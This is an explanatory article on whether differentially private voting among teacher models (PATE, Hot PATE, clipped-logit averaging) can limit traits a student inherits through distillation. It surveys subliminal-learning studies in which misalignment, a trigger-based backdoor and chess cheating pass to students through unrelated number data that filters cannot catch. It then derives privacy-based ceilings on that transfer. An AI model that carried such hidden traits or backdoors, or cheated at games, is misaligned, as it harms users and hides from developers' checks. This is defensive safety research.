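# Can noisy voting among teacher models limit the unwanted traits a student model inherits?

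## Inherited traits and differential privacy

Distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers use it mainly to get a smaller or cheaper model that behaves nearly as well as a large one. In the simplest version for language models, the teacher answers a large set of prompts, and the developer fine-tunes the student on the text of the answers. Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset. Language models produce text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and in some versions the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. In others, the student writes the text itself and the teacher only scores it.

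Text that a model writes for other models to train on is one kind of synthetic data. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey written mostly at Google, divides synthetic data by origin. Some comes from a general-purpose model following an instruction, and some from a model first trained on real records, such as users' messages. Developers commonly filter out a teacher's wrong or harmful answers before the student trains on them. This filtering relies on the assumption that whatever is wrong with the teacher will show in the text.

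Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) published evidence against that assumption in *Subliminal Learning*. They found that a student can acquire a teacher's trait from data whose content is unrelated to the trait, and they called this subliminal learning. A trait here is any behavioural disposition of a model, such as a preference or a habit of giving harmful advice. The peer-reviewed version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, appeared in *Nature* in 2026.

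Privacy researchers face a similar problem when they want to publish something useful about many people's records without letting the result depend much on any one of them. Their standard tool is differential privacy, a mathematical limit on the influence of a single record. One method built on it, Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles (PATE), trains a student model only on the noisy vote of many teachers. The noise limits what the student can learn about any one person, and it might also limit how much of any one teacher's disposition the student inherits.

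### The number-sequence experiments

Cloud and colleagues gave a trait to a copy of an ordinary language model, either by fine-tuning it or with a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before every conversation. This copy, the teacher, then received short lists of random numbers and continued them. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) reran the experiment with the original code in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. Their example of a system prompt begins "You love owls. You think about owls all the time." Each of their teachers produced 30,000 continuations.

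A filter discards every continuation that breaks a strict format. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that it removed between 23% and 38% of the data in the original number experiments. The experimenters drew 10,000 examples from the remainder and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the starting model, called the student, on them. A control student goes through the same training on numbers from a model without the trait, and both students then answer questions such as "What's your favorite animal?"

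With GPT-4.1 as the starting model, students named their teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, while students whose teacher had no favourite named the same animal or tree 12% of the time. These figures are from Nature Asia's press release for the journal version, *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step mathematical reasoning instead of numbers.

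Transfer is uneven across traits and models. In the rerun, a Qwen2.5-7B control student mentioned Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers about politicians, while the student of a Trump-favouring teacher did so in about 78%. But on the same model, students of teachers that favoured elephants, dogs or tigers were less likely than the control to name those animals. A third model family, Ministral, showed almost no transfer of any trait.

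Inheriting a favourite animal is harmless, so the concern is misalignment, which in this literature means a broad tendency to give harmful or hostile answers. Cloud and colleagues trained students on numbers from a misaligned teacher after removing numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and the students still became misaligned. Students trained on a misaligned teacher's mathematical reasoning also became misaligned, even though the experimenters had kept only correct and benign examples.

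*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller set of rates, though for smaller models and a different kind of data. The teachers were copies of Llama-3.1-8B trained on bad medical or sports answers. They gave misaligned but coherent replies to 83.3% of test prompts, compared with 6.7% for the untouched model. Each teacher then answered a varied set of harmless prompts, a second model removed replies that looked misaligned, and new students trained on the rest. These students gave misaligned but coherent replies to 57.6% of test prompts. Students trained on solutions to mathematics problems did so on 25.6%, still nearly four times the starting rate. The mathematics figure is probably the better guide to transfer through unrelated content, because answers to everyday questions can themselves be slightly biased. Rates were higher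 on both kinds of data (71.5% and 31.8%) when students matched the teacher's full token probabilities, which gave them more information per example.

Students can also inherit more complex traits. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French whenever the prompt contained a female name. This is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. After training on the teacher's number sequences, which contained neither names nor French, the student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on none with male names. In a second test, the teacher cheated in every game of chess against a computer opponent. A student trained on its numbers attempted to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the model before training. Both students trained on the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most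 likely tokens, so these results are weaker evidence about pipelines that pass on text alone.

Researchers have not found a reliable way to detect inherited traits by inspecting the data. Cloud and colleagues tried language models as detectors, with and without worked examples, and read many of the sequences themselves, but neither approach worked. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple statistical classifier to separate a panda-favouring teacher's numbers from the control's. It scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing. Traits seem no easier to detect in natural language. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) had biased teachers write faithful paraphrases. Students' preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the paraphrased text was unrelated to that preference and by 18.1 when the text contradicted it.

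The numbers must carry some signal of the trait, since the student learns it from them. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that shuffling the numbers within each response destroys this signal, which suggests that position matters. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that, in a set of very small models, transfer grew stronger during training as the teacher's choice of first number became less varied. Neither finding gives developers a filter they could run without already knowing the trait.

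Testing the student, the obvious fallback, can miss an inherited trait. Vo and colleagues built chains of models, each trained on numbers generated by the one before, starting with a teacher that mentioned owls in every test answer. The rate fell to 55.6% after one step and to 21.1% by the tenth generation. There were only three chains, two of them chosen because their teachers produced plenty of usable data, so these rates of decay may not be typical. More importantly, when the researchers removed the default system prompt at test time, the tenth-generation students never mentioned owls, but their internal activations were still shifted in the owl-favouring direction on every prompt.

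### Why the starting point matters

Traits mostly fail to transfer when the teacher and student started from different base models. Numbers generated by a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano changed the preferences of a student based on GPT-4.1 nano, but not those of a student based on Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did affect each other, which Cloud and colleagues attribute to a probable common ancestor. The journal version of their paper therefore widens the condition for transfer to base models that are the same "or behaviourally matched". The condition may also be partly due to the use of numbers as training data, since Vo and colleagues cite work by Aden-Ali and colleagues in which natural-language data transmitted a trait between different architectures.

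Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain the pattern. If teacher and student start from identical weights (a neural network's adjustable numbers), one sufficiently small step of gradient descent on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the inputs were. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, nudges every weight in the direction that reduces the error.

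The core of the argument is short, and Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, use the same algebra. Let θ₀ be the shared starting weights, and let d be the small change that gave the teacher its trait, so that the teacher's weights are θ₀ + d. On any input, the two models' outputs differ by approximately Jd, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights at θ₀. A gradient step of size η on half the squared difference changes the student's weights by

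Δ = η JᵀJd.

The inner product of the student's step Δ with the teacher's change d equals η‖Jd‖², which cannot be negative because η is positive. The student's step therefore has either a positive component along the teacher's change or none. If d was itself a gradient step on some objective, such as praising owls, then to a first approximation the student's step cannot make the student worse at that objective.

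For example, suppose a model has two weights, a and b, that both start at 0. Its output on a harmless prompt is a + b, and the trait grows with b. Training the teacher on the trait moves its b to 0.1, so on the harmless prompt the teacher outputs 0.1 and the student outputs 0. One training step of size 0.5 toward the teacher's output raises both of the student's weights by 0.05. This moves the student's b halfway to the teacher's without any training on the trait. If the student instead starts at a = 0.3, its output is 0.2 too high, so a step of the same size lowers both weights by 0.1 and b moves away from the trait.

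The theorem covers one training step, but real training takes thousands. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) studied a full training run of a small classifier of handwritten digits, a test case from the original work. The network has ten outputs for the digits and three meaningless spare ones. The teacher learned the digits, while the student learned only to match the teacher's spare outputs on images of random noise. The student still classified 55% of real digits correctly on average, compared with 10% for guessing. On 78% of steps, the update for matching the spare outputs also pointed very slightly in the direction that improves digit recognition. This slight but persistent alignment was enough to transfer the skill. When Kitkana and Arora subtracted that component from each update, accuracy dropped to chance,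 although the student still matched the spare outputs as well as before. However, in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, Zhang and Chen (2026) found that transfer weakens in networks of similar size once the teacher has moved far from the shared starting point.

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trace the transfer in language models largely to a single direction in the model's internal activations. A steering vector is a fixed vector added to those activations to push behaviour one way. A system prompt about a favourite animal acts on the teacher much like a steering vector, and the student ends up with a similar vector of its own. Removing the vector from the teacher while it generated numbers removed nearly all of the effect. Different models represent the same concept along different directions, which would explain why training on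 one model's numbers has so little effect on a different model. Blank and colleagues saw subliminal learning only under low-rank fine-tuning, which saves compute by training only a small set of added weights. Vo and colleagues report a dispute over whether the effect is merely an artefact of that method, though even an artefact would matter to anyone who trains that way.

### Differential privacy

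Unlike every safeguard so far, differential privacy limits influence without relying on recognising something in the data or in the student's behaviour. It is a property of some randomised procedures. Large technology companies and the US Census Bureau already use it, according to NIST, the US standards institute.

Let M be a procedure that takes a dataset and returns a random output. Call two datasets D and D′ neighbouring if they differ in one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets and every set S of possible outputs,

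P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

One record can therefore make an outcome at most e^ε times as likely, plus a small allowance δ. Because D and D′ can be swapped, the same inequality limits how much less likely a record can make an outcome. An ε of 0.1 permits a factor of about 1.1, an ε of 1 a factor of about 2.7, and an ε of 10 a factor of about 22,000. Ponomareva and colleagues describe values below 1 as strong and values below 10 as reasonable, which shows how far practitioners have relaxed the literal promise. δ is usually set below one divided by the number of records, so that the stricter bound without δ rarely fails.

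Randomised response, a survey technique for embarrassing questions, is perhaps the simplest example of differential privacy. A surveyor asks people whether they have evaded tax. Each person secretly tosses a coin. On heads, the person answers truthfully. On tails, the person tosses again and says yes for heads and no for tails. An evader then says yes with probability 3/4 and a non-evader with probability 1/4. The ratio is 3 for a yes and also for a no, so epsilon is ln 3, or about 1.1, and delta is 0. If the surveyor initially thought a respondent had a 10% chance of being an evader, a yes raises that to only 25%. The surveyor can still estimate how many people in a large group are evaders. If a share p of respondents are evaders, the expected share of yes answers is 1/4 + p/2, so 400 yeses from 1,000 people suggest about 300 evaders.

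The privacy unit is the chosen definition of "one record". It can be a single message, everything one user ever wrote, or all of a hospital's patient records. The definition of differential privacy doesn't require units to correspond to people, so a unit can also be a whole teacher. D and D′ are then neighbouring ensembles, meaning two sets of teachers that differ in one member. Larger units are harder to find in sufficient numbers. Ponomareva and colleagues note that private fine-tuning of a language model typically needs at least tens of thousands of units, and that it would be hard to find that many hospitals. They also warn that guarantees are comparable only if they use the same notion of "differing". Swapping one unit for another is a bigger change than removing one, and a guarantee that covers swaps is about twice as strong at the same epsilon.

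Privacy loss adds up over repeated outputs, a property called composition. If the same person answers the tax question ten times with fresh coin flips, the permitted factor grows from 3 to 3¹⁰, or 59,049, and the true answer soon becomes clear. In the basic version, the epsilons and deltas are added together. A sharper theorem gives a smaller total epsilon when there are many small releases. For a hundred outputs at epsilon 0.1 each, addition gives a total epsilon of 10, but the sharper theorem gives about 5.9 if one accepts an extra delta of 0.00001.

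Group privacy extends the guarantee to several units that change together, but the guarantee is weaker. If a system protects each account at epsilon 1, someone with two accounts is protected at epsilon 2. Epsilon is multiplied by the size of the group, so the factor by which an output's probability may change grows exponentially, and a bound that is tight for one unit can be very loose for twenty.

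Post-processing a differentially private output does not weaken the guarantee, as long as the processing does not use the protected input again. A developer can sort the output, edit it, publish it or train any number of models on it. If a group of teachers produces a training set through a differentially private procedure whose unit of privacy is one teacher, the same bound covers every student trained on that set and everything those students write, provided no teacher influences the training in any other way.

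The bound applies to every set S of possible outputs, including sets that nobody has thought to look for. Filtering requires a visible sign of the trait, and no one could find one in the number sequences. Limiting a teacher's total influence doesn't require such a sign, so it might work where filtering fails.

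## How noisy voting works, for labels and for text

In *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data* (2016), Papernot, Abadi and colleagues designed PATE for classification, where a model gives each input one label from a fixed list. The developer splits the sensitive records, such as patients' medical histories, into parts that don't overlap and trains a separate teacher on each, using any training method. The teachers then label inputs that are not sensitive, such as public images. For each input, the developer counts how many teachers chose each label, adds random noise to each count, and releases only the label with the highest noisy count. A student trains on the released labels. The developer publishes the student and keeps the teachers and the exact counts secret.

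Training a student fixes the number of answers the teachers give. If they answered users' questions directly, each answer would add to the privacy loss, which would grow for as long as the service ran. In one experiment, 250 teachers labelled only 100 images of handwritten digits, and the student trained on those and about 8,900 unlabelled ones. Everything the student does afterwards is post-processing of the teachers' answers, so the privacy guarantee holds even if someone inspects the student's weights.

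The privacy guarantee is defined for a change to one record, but the proof covers a much larger change. The teachers train on disjoint parts of the data, so altering one record affects only one teacher. Because nobody can predict how a neural network will respond to one altered record, Papernot and colleagues assume that this teacher's votes can change arbitrarily. They call this assumption pessimistic, and for privacy it usually is. It is useful for studying inherited traits because the same bound then covers replacing a whole teacher with any other, including one that has an unwanted trait.

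### One vote among 100 teachers

Suppose 100 teachers sort emails into "spam" and "not spam", and 80 of them label a certain email as spam. The developer adds noise from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric around zero and has a sharp peak there. At a scale of 10, the noise moves each count up or down by 10 votes on average. "Not spam" wins only if the noise makes up a gap of 60 votes. With two labels, a gap g and a noise scale b, the chance of that is

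(2 + g/b)/4 · e^(−g/b),

which here comes to 0.50%.

If a teacher that votes "not spam" replaces one of the 80, the count becomes 79 to 21, the gap shrinks to 58, and the chance that "not spam" wins rises to 0.59%, 1.19 times what it was. The general guarantee for this kind of vote is an epsilon of 2/b, because a switched vote lowers one count by one and raises another by one. With b = 10, epsilon is 0.2, so replacing a single teacher can never multiply the chance of any label by more than e^0.2, or about 1.22, however the other 99 vote.

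The noise matters most in close votes. Without it, "spam" would always win a 51–49 vote, and replacing one teacher would make the vote a tie. With the noise, "spam" wins a 51–49 vote about 55% of the time and a tied vote 50% of the time, so replacing that teacher lowers its chance of winning by only about 5 percentage points.

Larger ensembles tolerate more noise, because the gap in votes between labels grows with the number of teachers while each teacher still casts only one vote. The supply of data limits the number of teachers, because they split the records among them. With 250 teachers, each gets 1/250 of the records, and as more are added, each eventually has too few to learn the task.

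### Why agreement costs less privacy

In the digit experiment the noise scale was 20, so each answer had an epsilon of 0.1. Even under the sharper composition theorem, the total for 100 such answers is 5.80, but Papernot and colleagues reported 2.04. They used data-dependent accounting, which calculates epsilon from the votes the teachers actually cast instead of the worst votes they could have cast.

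In the email example, worst-case accounting assigns an epsilon of 0.2 to each vote, while data-dependent accounting assigns a far smaller one to the 80–20 vote. In that vote, "spam" comes out 99.5% of the time, and replacing a teacher lowers that to 99.4%. Someone who sees the answer "spam" learns almost nothing about any one teacher, because the two probabilities differ by a factor of only 1.001. The answer "not spam" would reveal more, but it comes up only once in 200 votes. In the 51–49 vote, replacing a teacher changes the probability of both labels by about 10%, so either answer reveals something about that teacher.

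Let q be an upper bound on the probability that the noisy vote outputs a label other than the leading one. The vote's privacy loss has an upper bound that depends on q and the amount of noise, and this bound falls to zero as q does. The privacy bound does not depend on whether the leading label is correct.

This kind of accounting produces an epsilon that depends on the sensitive votes, so publishing it can reveal something about them. One remedy is to add noise to the published figure too. The 2.04 does not include this extra noise, although Papernot and colleagues put its scale below 0.5. Flemings, Razaviyayn and Annavaram (2024) also object, in *Differentially Private Next-Token Prediction of Large Language Models*, that even checking whether the running total has passed a budget leaks information. A data-dependent epsilon is also specific to the teachers that voted and the inputs they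 voted on, so a developer who swaps in new teachers has to calculate it again.

Close votes weaken the privacy guarantee most and are also the most likely to produce a wrong label. *Scalable Private Learning with PATE* (Papernot, Song and colleagues, 2018) therefore added a way to skip them, called Confident-GNMax. It first adds Gaussian (bell-curve) noise to the highest vote count and compares the result with an agreement threshold. If the noisy count falls short, the student gets no label for that input. Otherwise, the procedure adds fresh, smaller noise to every count and releases the label with the highest result.

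The threshold is usually between 60% and 80% of the number of teachers. The check adds to the privacy loss for every input, whether or not the input gets a label, so it uses much more noise than the answer does. On the handwritten digits, with 250 teachers, the threshold was 200 votes, and the noise had a standard deviation of 150 votes for the check and 40 for the answer. At these settings, even a unanimous vote passes the check only about 63% of the time. An input whose leading label has just 100 votes still passes about 25% of the time, so the threshold makes weakly supported answers rarer but does not exclude them.

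Another variant, Interactive-GNMax, also uses less of the privacy budget on inputs where the student already agrees with the teachers. In experiments with it, Papernot and colleagues used between a third and a half of the budget on the checks alone.

They also credited part of their improvement to Gaussian noise, which produces extreme values less often than Laplace noise. When the leading label is ahead by four times the noise scale, a given rival label overtakes it about 2.7% of the time under Laplace noise and 0.2% under Gaussian noise. But the practical benefit may be small, since *Beyond Laplace and Gaussian* (2025) reports nearly equivalent trade-offs between privacy and accuracy for the two.

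### From labels to tokens

A language model writes one token at a time, so an ensemble of language models can vote on each token. Each teacher votes for a next token based on the text so far. The winning token is added to the end of every teacher's text, and the process repeats.

PATE in its original form works poorly for text. A digit has ten possible labels, but Google's Gemma model chooses among 256,128 tokens. If every token gets its own noise, some irrelevant token is likely to receive a very large amount by chance. In *Private prediction for large-scale synthetic text generation*, Amin, Bie and colleagues (2024) calculated the effect on an earlier method that adds noise to each token's average probability. To match the privacy of their own method, the noise would need a standard deviation of at least 0.2. Even if all the teachers were certain of the next token, a wrong one would win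 about 15% of the time, and the chance of writing 30 tokens without such an error would be below 1%.

Text also takes many more votes, hundreds for a paragraph compared with one for a label, and each vote weakens the privacy guarantee. Unlike a digit, which has one right label, a sentence can continue in many good ways, so teachers that agree completely about which words are plausible can still vote for different ones.

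Some early systems, such as SeqPATE (Tian and colleagues, 2022), restricted the variety. *Hot PATE* (Cohen, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes SeqPATE as averaging the teachers' probabilities for the next token and keeping only the most likely candidates.

PMixED, built by Flemings and colleagues, adds no noise. It fine-tunes one teacher on each disjoint part of a private text collection. To save memory, the teachers share a base model and differ only in a small set of added weights. For each token, PMixED mixes each teacher's probabilities with those of a public model that has not trained on the private text. It gives the teacher as much weight as possible while keeping the mixture within a set distance of the public model. It then averages the mixtures and draws a token at random from the result. The privacy comes from the random draw and the limit on each mixture's distance from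 the public model. A follow-up, *Adaptively Private Next-Token Prediction of Large Language Models* (2024), repeats PMixED's privacy analysis, in which neighbouring datasets amount to adding or removing one whole model from the ensemble. The bound therefore applies to a teacher as well as to a record.

PMixED's teachers are trained separately, as in PATE, which takes a lot of compute and memory. Ponomareva and colleagues note that such systems need more than 30 trained models, all loaded at the same time. Most later systems instead use a single model with many prompts, each containing different private examples. A "teacher" in these systems is the shared model together with one prompt, so the teachers have identical weights and differ only in the examples they are given.

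### Averaging clipped scores

Amin and colleagues work this way. They gave a small version of Gemma a separate prompt for each private record, along the lines of "Please generate text similar to:" followed by the record. They sorted the prompts into disjoint batches of about 250 and wrote each synthetic document with one batch. To choose the next token, the method does the following:

1. The model reads each prompt in the batch, followed by the text so far, and gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit.
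2. The method clips each prompt's list of scores so that they all lie between −c and c.
3. It adds up the clipped scores for each token and divides by the expected batch size.
4. It turns the averages into probabilities and draws a token at random.

The last step divides each token's score by a temperature, then applies the softmax function, which makes each token's probability proportional to the exponential of its divided score. Higher temperatures spread the probability more evenly across tokens.

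The clipping formula, for a list of scores z, is

clip(z)ᵢ = max(−c, zᵢ − maxⱼ zⱼ + c).

This shifts all the scores so that the highest equals c, then raises any below −c to −c. If c is 10, scores of 30, 28 and 2 become 10, 8 and −10. The shift doesn't change the probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. The only distortion comes from raising the low scores, which makes tokens far below the top token slightly more likely.

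The method needs no added noise, because a language model already draws its tokens at random. It only has to limit how much any single prompt can change the odds. Amin and colleagues got good results with c set to 10, a batch size of 250 and a temperature of 2. Suppose one prompt is added under these settings, and its scores put "owl" far above everything else. After clipping, it contributes +10 to "owl" and −10 to every other token. Dividing by 250 and then by 2 leaves changes of +0.02 and −0.02, so the probability of "owl" rises by a factor of at most e^0.04, or about 4%. No prompt can have a larger effect on any one token, however extreme its scores were before clipping. Privacy researchers call this kind of weighted random choice the exponential mechanism.

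The full algorithm also tries to limit privacy loss on tokens that are easy to guess. Before each draw, it runs the same model on a public prompt that contains no private record. It measures the distance between this public prediction and the average prediction from the private prompts by summing the differences in probability over all tokens. It then adds noise to the distance and compares it with a noisy threshold. If the noisy distance is below the threshold, the algorithm draws the next token from the public prediction. Otherwise, it uses the private prompts. With a standard method called the sparse vector technique, the total privacy loss depends on the number of tokens drawn using the private prompts, not on the number drawn from the public prediction.

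The share of tokens that had to come from the private prompts varies a lot with the material. It was as low as 20% for structured records about films, in which punctuation and field names are easy to predict. It was around 90% in a re-implementation for the benchmark *SynBench* (2025), which used a different dataset and settings loosened until the text was coherent.

Public tokens, which come from the public model's predictions, bypass the vote. This does not weaken privacy, because those predictions do not draw on the private records. But any trait of the public model can reach the student through these tokens, and the privacy guarantee does not limit this.

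The method also uses less of the privacy budget because its batches are disjoint. Each private record influences only the documents that its own batch produces, so the privacy losses from different batches do not add up. An ensemble of trained models that voted on every document would not have this advantage.

Ponomareva and colleagues recommend a simplified version, without the public tokens, as a strong baseline for generating large amounts of private text. They also recommend an extension from *InvisibleInk* (2025), which clips each token's score relative to the public model's score for that token. The clipping range then covers only what the private text adds to the public prediction, not general knowledge of the language.

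### Hot PATE and shared randomness

Cohen and colleagues, in a paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, consider cases where many answers are good. If 100 teachers each pick independently among 20 equally good tokens, each token gets about five votes. Noise large enough to hide one teacher's vote will also hide much of the difference between five votes and none. When there are more good answers, each receives fewer votes, so the vote can tolerate less noise.

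Restricting the candidates, as SeqPATE does, makes it easier for teachers to agree but loses variety. Cohen and colleagues object to this loss because, in text generation, the spread of plausible answers is the knowledge the student should acquire. Their solution, Hot PATE, named for sampling temperature, coordinates the teachers' random choices so that they agree more often, without changing any teacher's probabilities.

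At each step, Hot PATE draws a random number u for each token in the vocabulary and gives the same numbers to all the teachers. The numbers come from an exponential distribution, in which small values are the most common. Each teacher divides its probability for each token by that token's u and votes for the token with the largest result. A very small u therefore raises that token's result for every teacher.

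Suppose the candidates are "The", "A" and "In", and their random numbers are 0.9, 0.2 and 1.5. One teacher gives the three words probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Dividing each probability by the word's random number gives 0.56, 1.5 and 0.13, so the teacher votes for "A", which has the largest result. A second teacher, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15, also votes for "A". A third gives "The" a probability of 0.7 and "A" only 0.1, so it votes for "The" even though "A" has the smallest random number. On the next draw, a different word may have the smallest number. Over many draws, the first teacher still votes for "The" half the time, which matches the probability it gives that word.

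Two teachers with identical probabilities always cast the same vote. Otherwise, the chance that they agree is (1 − d)/(1 + d), where d is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. For the first two teachers above, d is 0.1 and they agree 82% of the time, compared with about 41% if they voted independently.

The privacy analysis is the same as in PATE. The random numbers contain no information about the teachers, and each teacher votes without seeing the other votes, so replacing one teacher still changes at most one vote. A developer can therefore apply any of PATE's noisy procedures to the resulting counts.

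Shared randomness also distinguishes between cases where the teachers' average probability is the same. Suppose that in one case all 100 teachers give a token a probability of 10%, and in another ten teachers give it 100% and the other 90 give it none. The average is 10% in both cases, and with independent voting the token gets around ten votes in each. With shared randomness, if the teachers in the first case also agree on the probabilities of all other tokens, the token gets all 100 votes on a tenth of the draws and none on the rest. In the second case it gets exactly ten votes every time. A threshold of 50 votes would therefore accept the token a tenth of the time in the first case and never in the second.

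Cohen and colleagues were concerned with private details, such as a name that appears in only a few records, but the same vote counting applies to traits. The vote would block a word that only ten teachers always choose because of a quirk, but would let through a word that every teacher uses occasionally.

They turn this distinction into a formal guarantee, called diversity preservation, with two requirements:

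- **Transfer.** If at least τ of the n teachers give a token a probability of q or more, and c is the number of teachers that do, then the token's probability in the output is at least β · (c/n) · q.
- **Relevance.** No token's probability in the output is more than γ times its average probability across the teachers.

τ is the minimum number of supporting teachers, and β and γ are constants that set how faithful the output must be. With a smaller τ, views with less support still reach the student. Cohen and colleagues prove that a differentially private version of Hot PATE meets both requirements with γ = 1 and τ = 4 ln(1/δ)/ε. For a single token with δ = 0.00001, τ is about 46 teachers at ε = 1 and about 460 at ε = 0.1. Under stronger privacy, an opinion therefore needs more supporters before its transfer to the student is guaranteed.

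The guarantee is fairly weak in absolute terms. In a version with a fixed threshold and no noise, β is 0.17. If all 100 teachers gave a token a 10% chance, the guaranteed chance would be only 1.7%, although the actual chance would be 10% if the teachers were identical.

Cohen and colleagues tested how votes are distributed by giving a Llama model 10,000 prompts about an imaginary planet where certain numbers are edible. Each prompt listed the same 100 edible numbers in a different order, plus a private number unique to that prompt, and asked for an example. No number got much more than 3% of the votes with independent voting, but with shared randomness, at least one number got more than 25% in most draws. The experiment compared these counts with thresholds as a stand-in for noise, so it provides evidence about how well the votes concentrate but doesn't test a finished private dataset.

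In a second experiment, 512 prompts each contained ten instructions from a public collection, and the model wrote a new instruction in the same style. With shared randomness, the leading token was consistently ahead of the runner-up by more than 40% of all votes, while with independent voting the lead was often very small. Under data-dependent accounting, the privacy loss is smaller when the lead is large, so shared randomness can reduce privacy loss as well as preserve variety.

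Hot PATE returns a failure when no token reaches the required support. This happens, for example, when a prompt asks for a patient's ID number, because every teacher has a different answer. The developer can then draw new random numbers and try again, rewrite the prompt, or take the token from a default model. The last option puts no limit on the default model's influence, a drawback it shares with the public tokens in the method of Amin and colleagues.

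Both of Hot PATE's experiments used one model with many prompts, but its framework also allows separately fine-tuned teachers. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani (2026) combined shared randomness with fine-tuned teachers in *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation*. They fine-tuned 128 sets of added weights for the small model GPT-2, each on half of a text collection, with the halves overlapping. The system picks one set at random to be the real model, adds noise to its votes only where the 128 disagree, and releases the winning tokens.

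Their guarantee uses a different definition of privacy. It limits how much an observer can learn, on average, about which set is the real one, but does not hold separately for every pair of neighbouring ensembles. It also does not keep any particular content out of the text. When the researchers forced some of the teachers to memorise a planted string, the system still produced the string, at essentially the same rate whether or not the real model had memorised it.

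## What the guarantee proves about a trait held by a few teachers

Suppose 100 teachers vote on a training set and one of them favours owls. Differential privacy limits how much that teacher can change the released votes. From this we can derive a limit on how often the student will favour owls.

### From votes to traits

Let E be the ensemble with the owl-favouring teacher, and E′ the same ensemble with that teacher replaced by an ordinary one. The voting procedure M turns an ensemble into a training set. F is everything the developer does afterwards, such as editing the data, choosing a base model and training it, so F(M(E)) is the finished student. Assume M is (ε, δ)-differentially private, with a whole teacher as the privacy unit.

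Because F is post-processing, the student has the same guarantee as the votes. The guarantee covers every set of possible outputs, including S, the set of students that show the trait. It follows that

P[F(M(E)) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[F(M(E′)) ∈ S] + δ.

If p is the probability that the student favours owls when the owl-favouring teacher is included, and q is the probability when it is left out, the guarantee is p ≤ e^ε q + δ. Both probabilities account for the noise in the votes and the randomness of training.

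The developer can choose any cutoff for S. For example, S might contain the students that name owls in more than half of their answers. If 1% of students trained without the teacher do that, then at epsilon 1, at most about 2.7% of students trained with the teacher will.

Experiments usually report an average rate instead, such as the share of answers that name an owl. The same inequality holds for averages. Let r be a student's trait rate, between 0 and 1. The average of r equals the area under the curve P[r > t] as t runs from 0 to 1. For each t, the students with r above t form a set, so the guarantee applies to them, and adding up over all t gives

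average r with the teacher ≤ e^ε · (average r without it) + δ.

*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (2018) proves this step as a lemma for any bounded output and calls it "rather obvious but not previously enunciated". The protected units there were the pixels of an image, and the aim was to stop small changes to the image from changing a classifier's answer.

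At a large epsilon, e^ε q exceeds 100% and the inequality limits nothing. A companion bound comes from the students that do not show the trait. Swapping E and E′ and applying the guarantee to those students gives 1 − q ≤ e^ε(1 − p) + δ, or

p ≤ 1 − e^(−ε)(1 − q − δ).

The two bounds above can also be stated as limits on an observer's error rates. An observer who sees only the student could guess that the owl-favouring teacher voted whenever the student shows the trait. The observer would raise a false alarm with probability q and miss the teacher with probability 1 − p. The survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal, 2025) explains that the privacy guarantee is equivalent to two constraints on these error rates. Substituting q and 1 − p into the constraints gives the two bounds. *Canonical Noise Distributions and Private Hypothesis Tests* (2021) credits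 this formulation to Wasserman and Zhou and to Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath.

None of these works is about inherited traits. The application to traits and the numbers that follow are direct deductions from published results, with the teacher as the privacy unit and S as the set of students with a trait.

### The ceiling on a single teacher

The table uses two control rates from the number-sequence experiments: 12% for a favourite animal or tree, which rose to more than 60% with a biased teacher, and 0.06% for Donald Trump, which rose to 78%. For each control rate, the table shows the highest average rate the guarantee allows once the unwanted teacher votes. These figures leave out δ.

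| Epsilon | Ceiling if the rate is 12% without the teacher | Ceiling if the rate is 0.06% without the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13% | 0.07% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 33% | 0.16% |
| 2 | 88% | 0.44% |
| 3 | 96% | 1.2% |
| 5 | 99.4% | 8.9% |

At epsilon 1, the ceiling for the common trait is 12% times 2.72, or 33%. At epsilon 3, the same multiplication gives 241%, so the companion bound sets the ceiling instead, at 96%. The companion bound becomes the lower of the two just below epsilon 2.

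A jump from 12% to 60% is a factor of five, so any epsilon below ln 5, about 1.6, rules it out. For the rare trait, an epsilon of 7 is just low enough to rule out a jump from 0.06% to 78%. The guarantee therefore protects the student much more against a rare trait than a common one, provided that δ is well below the starting rate. A δ of 0.00001 adds only 0.001 percentage points to the ceiling, but a δ of 0.001 would add 0.1 points, which is more than the starting rate of 0.06%.

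At an epsilon of 10, both ceilings are above 99.99%, so a budget considered reasonable for personal records may provide no useful guarantee about traits.

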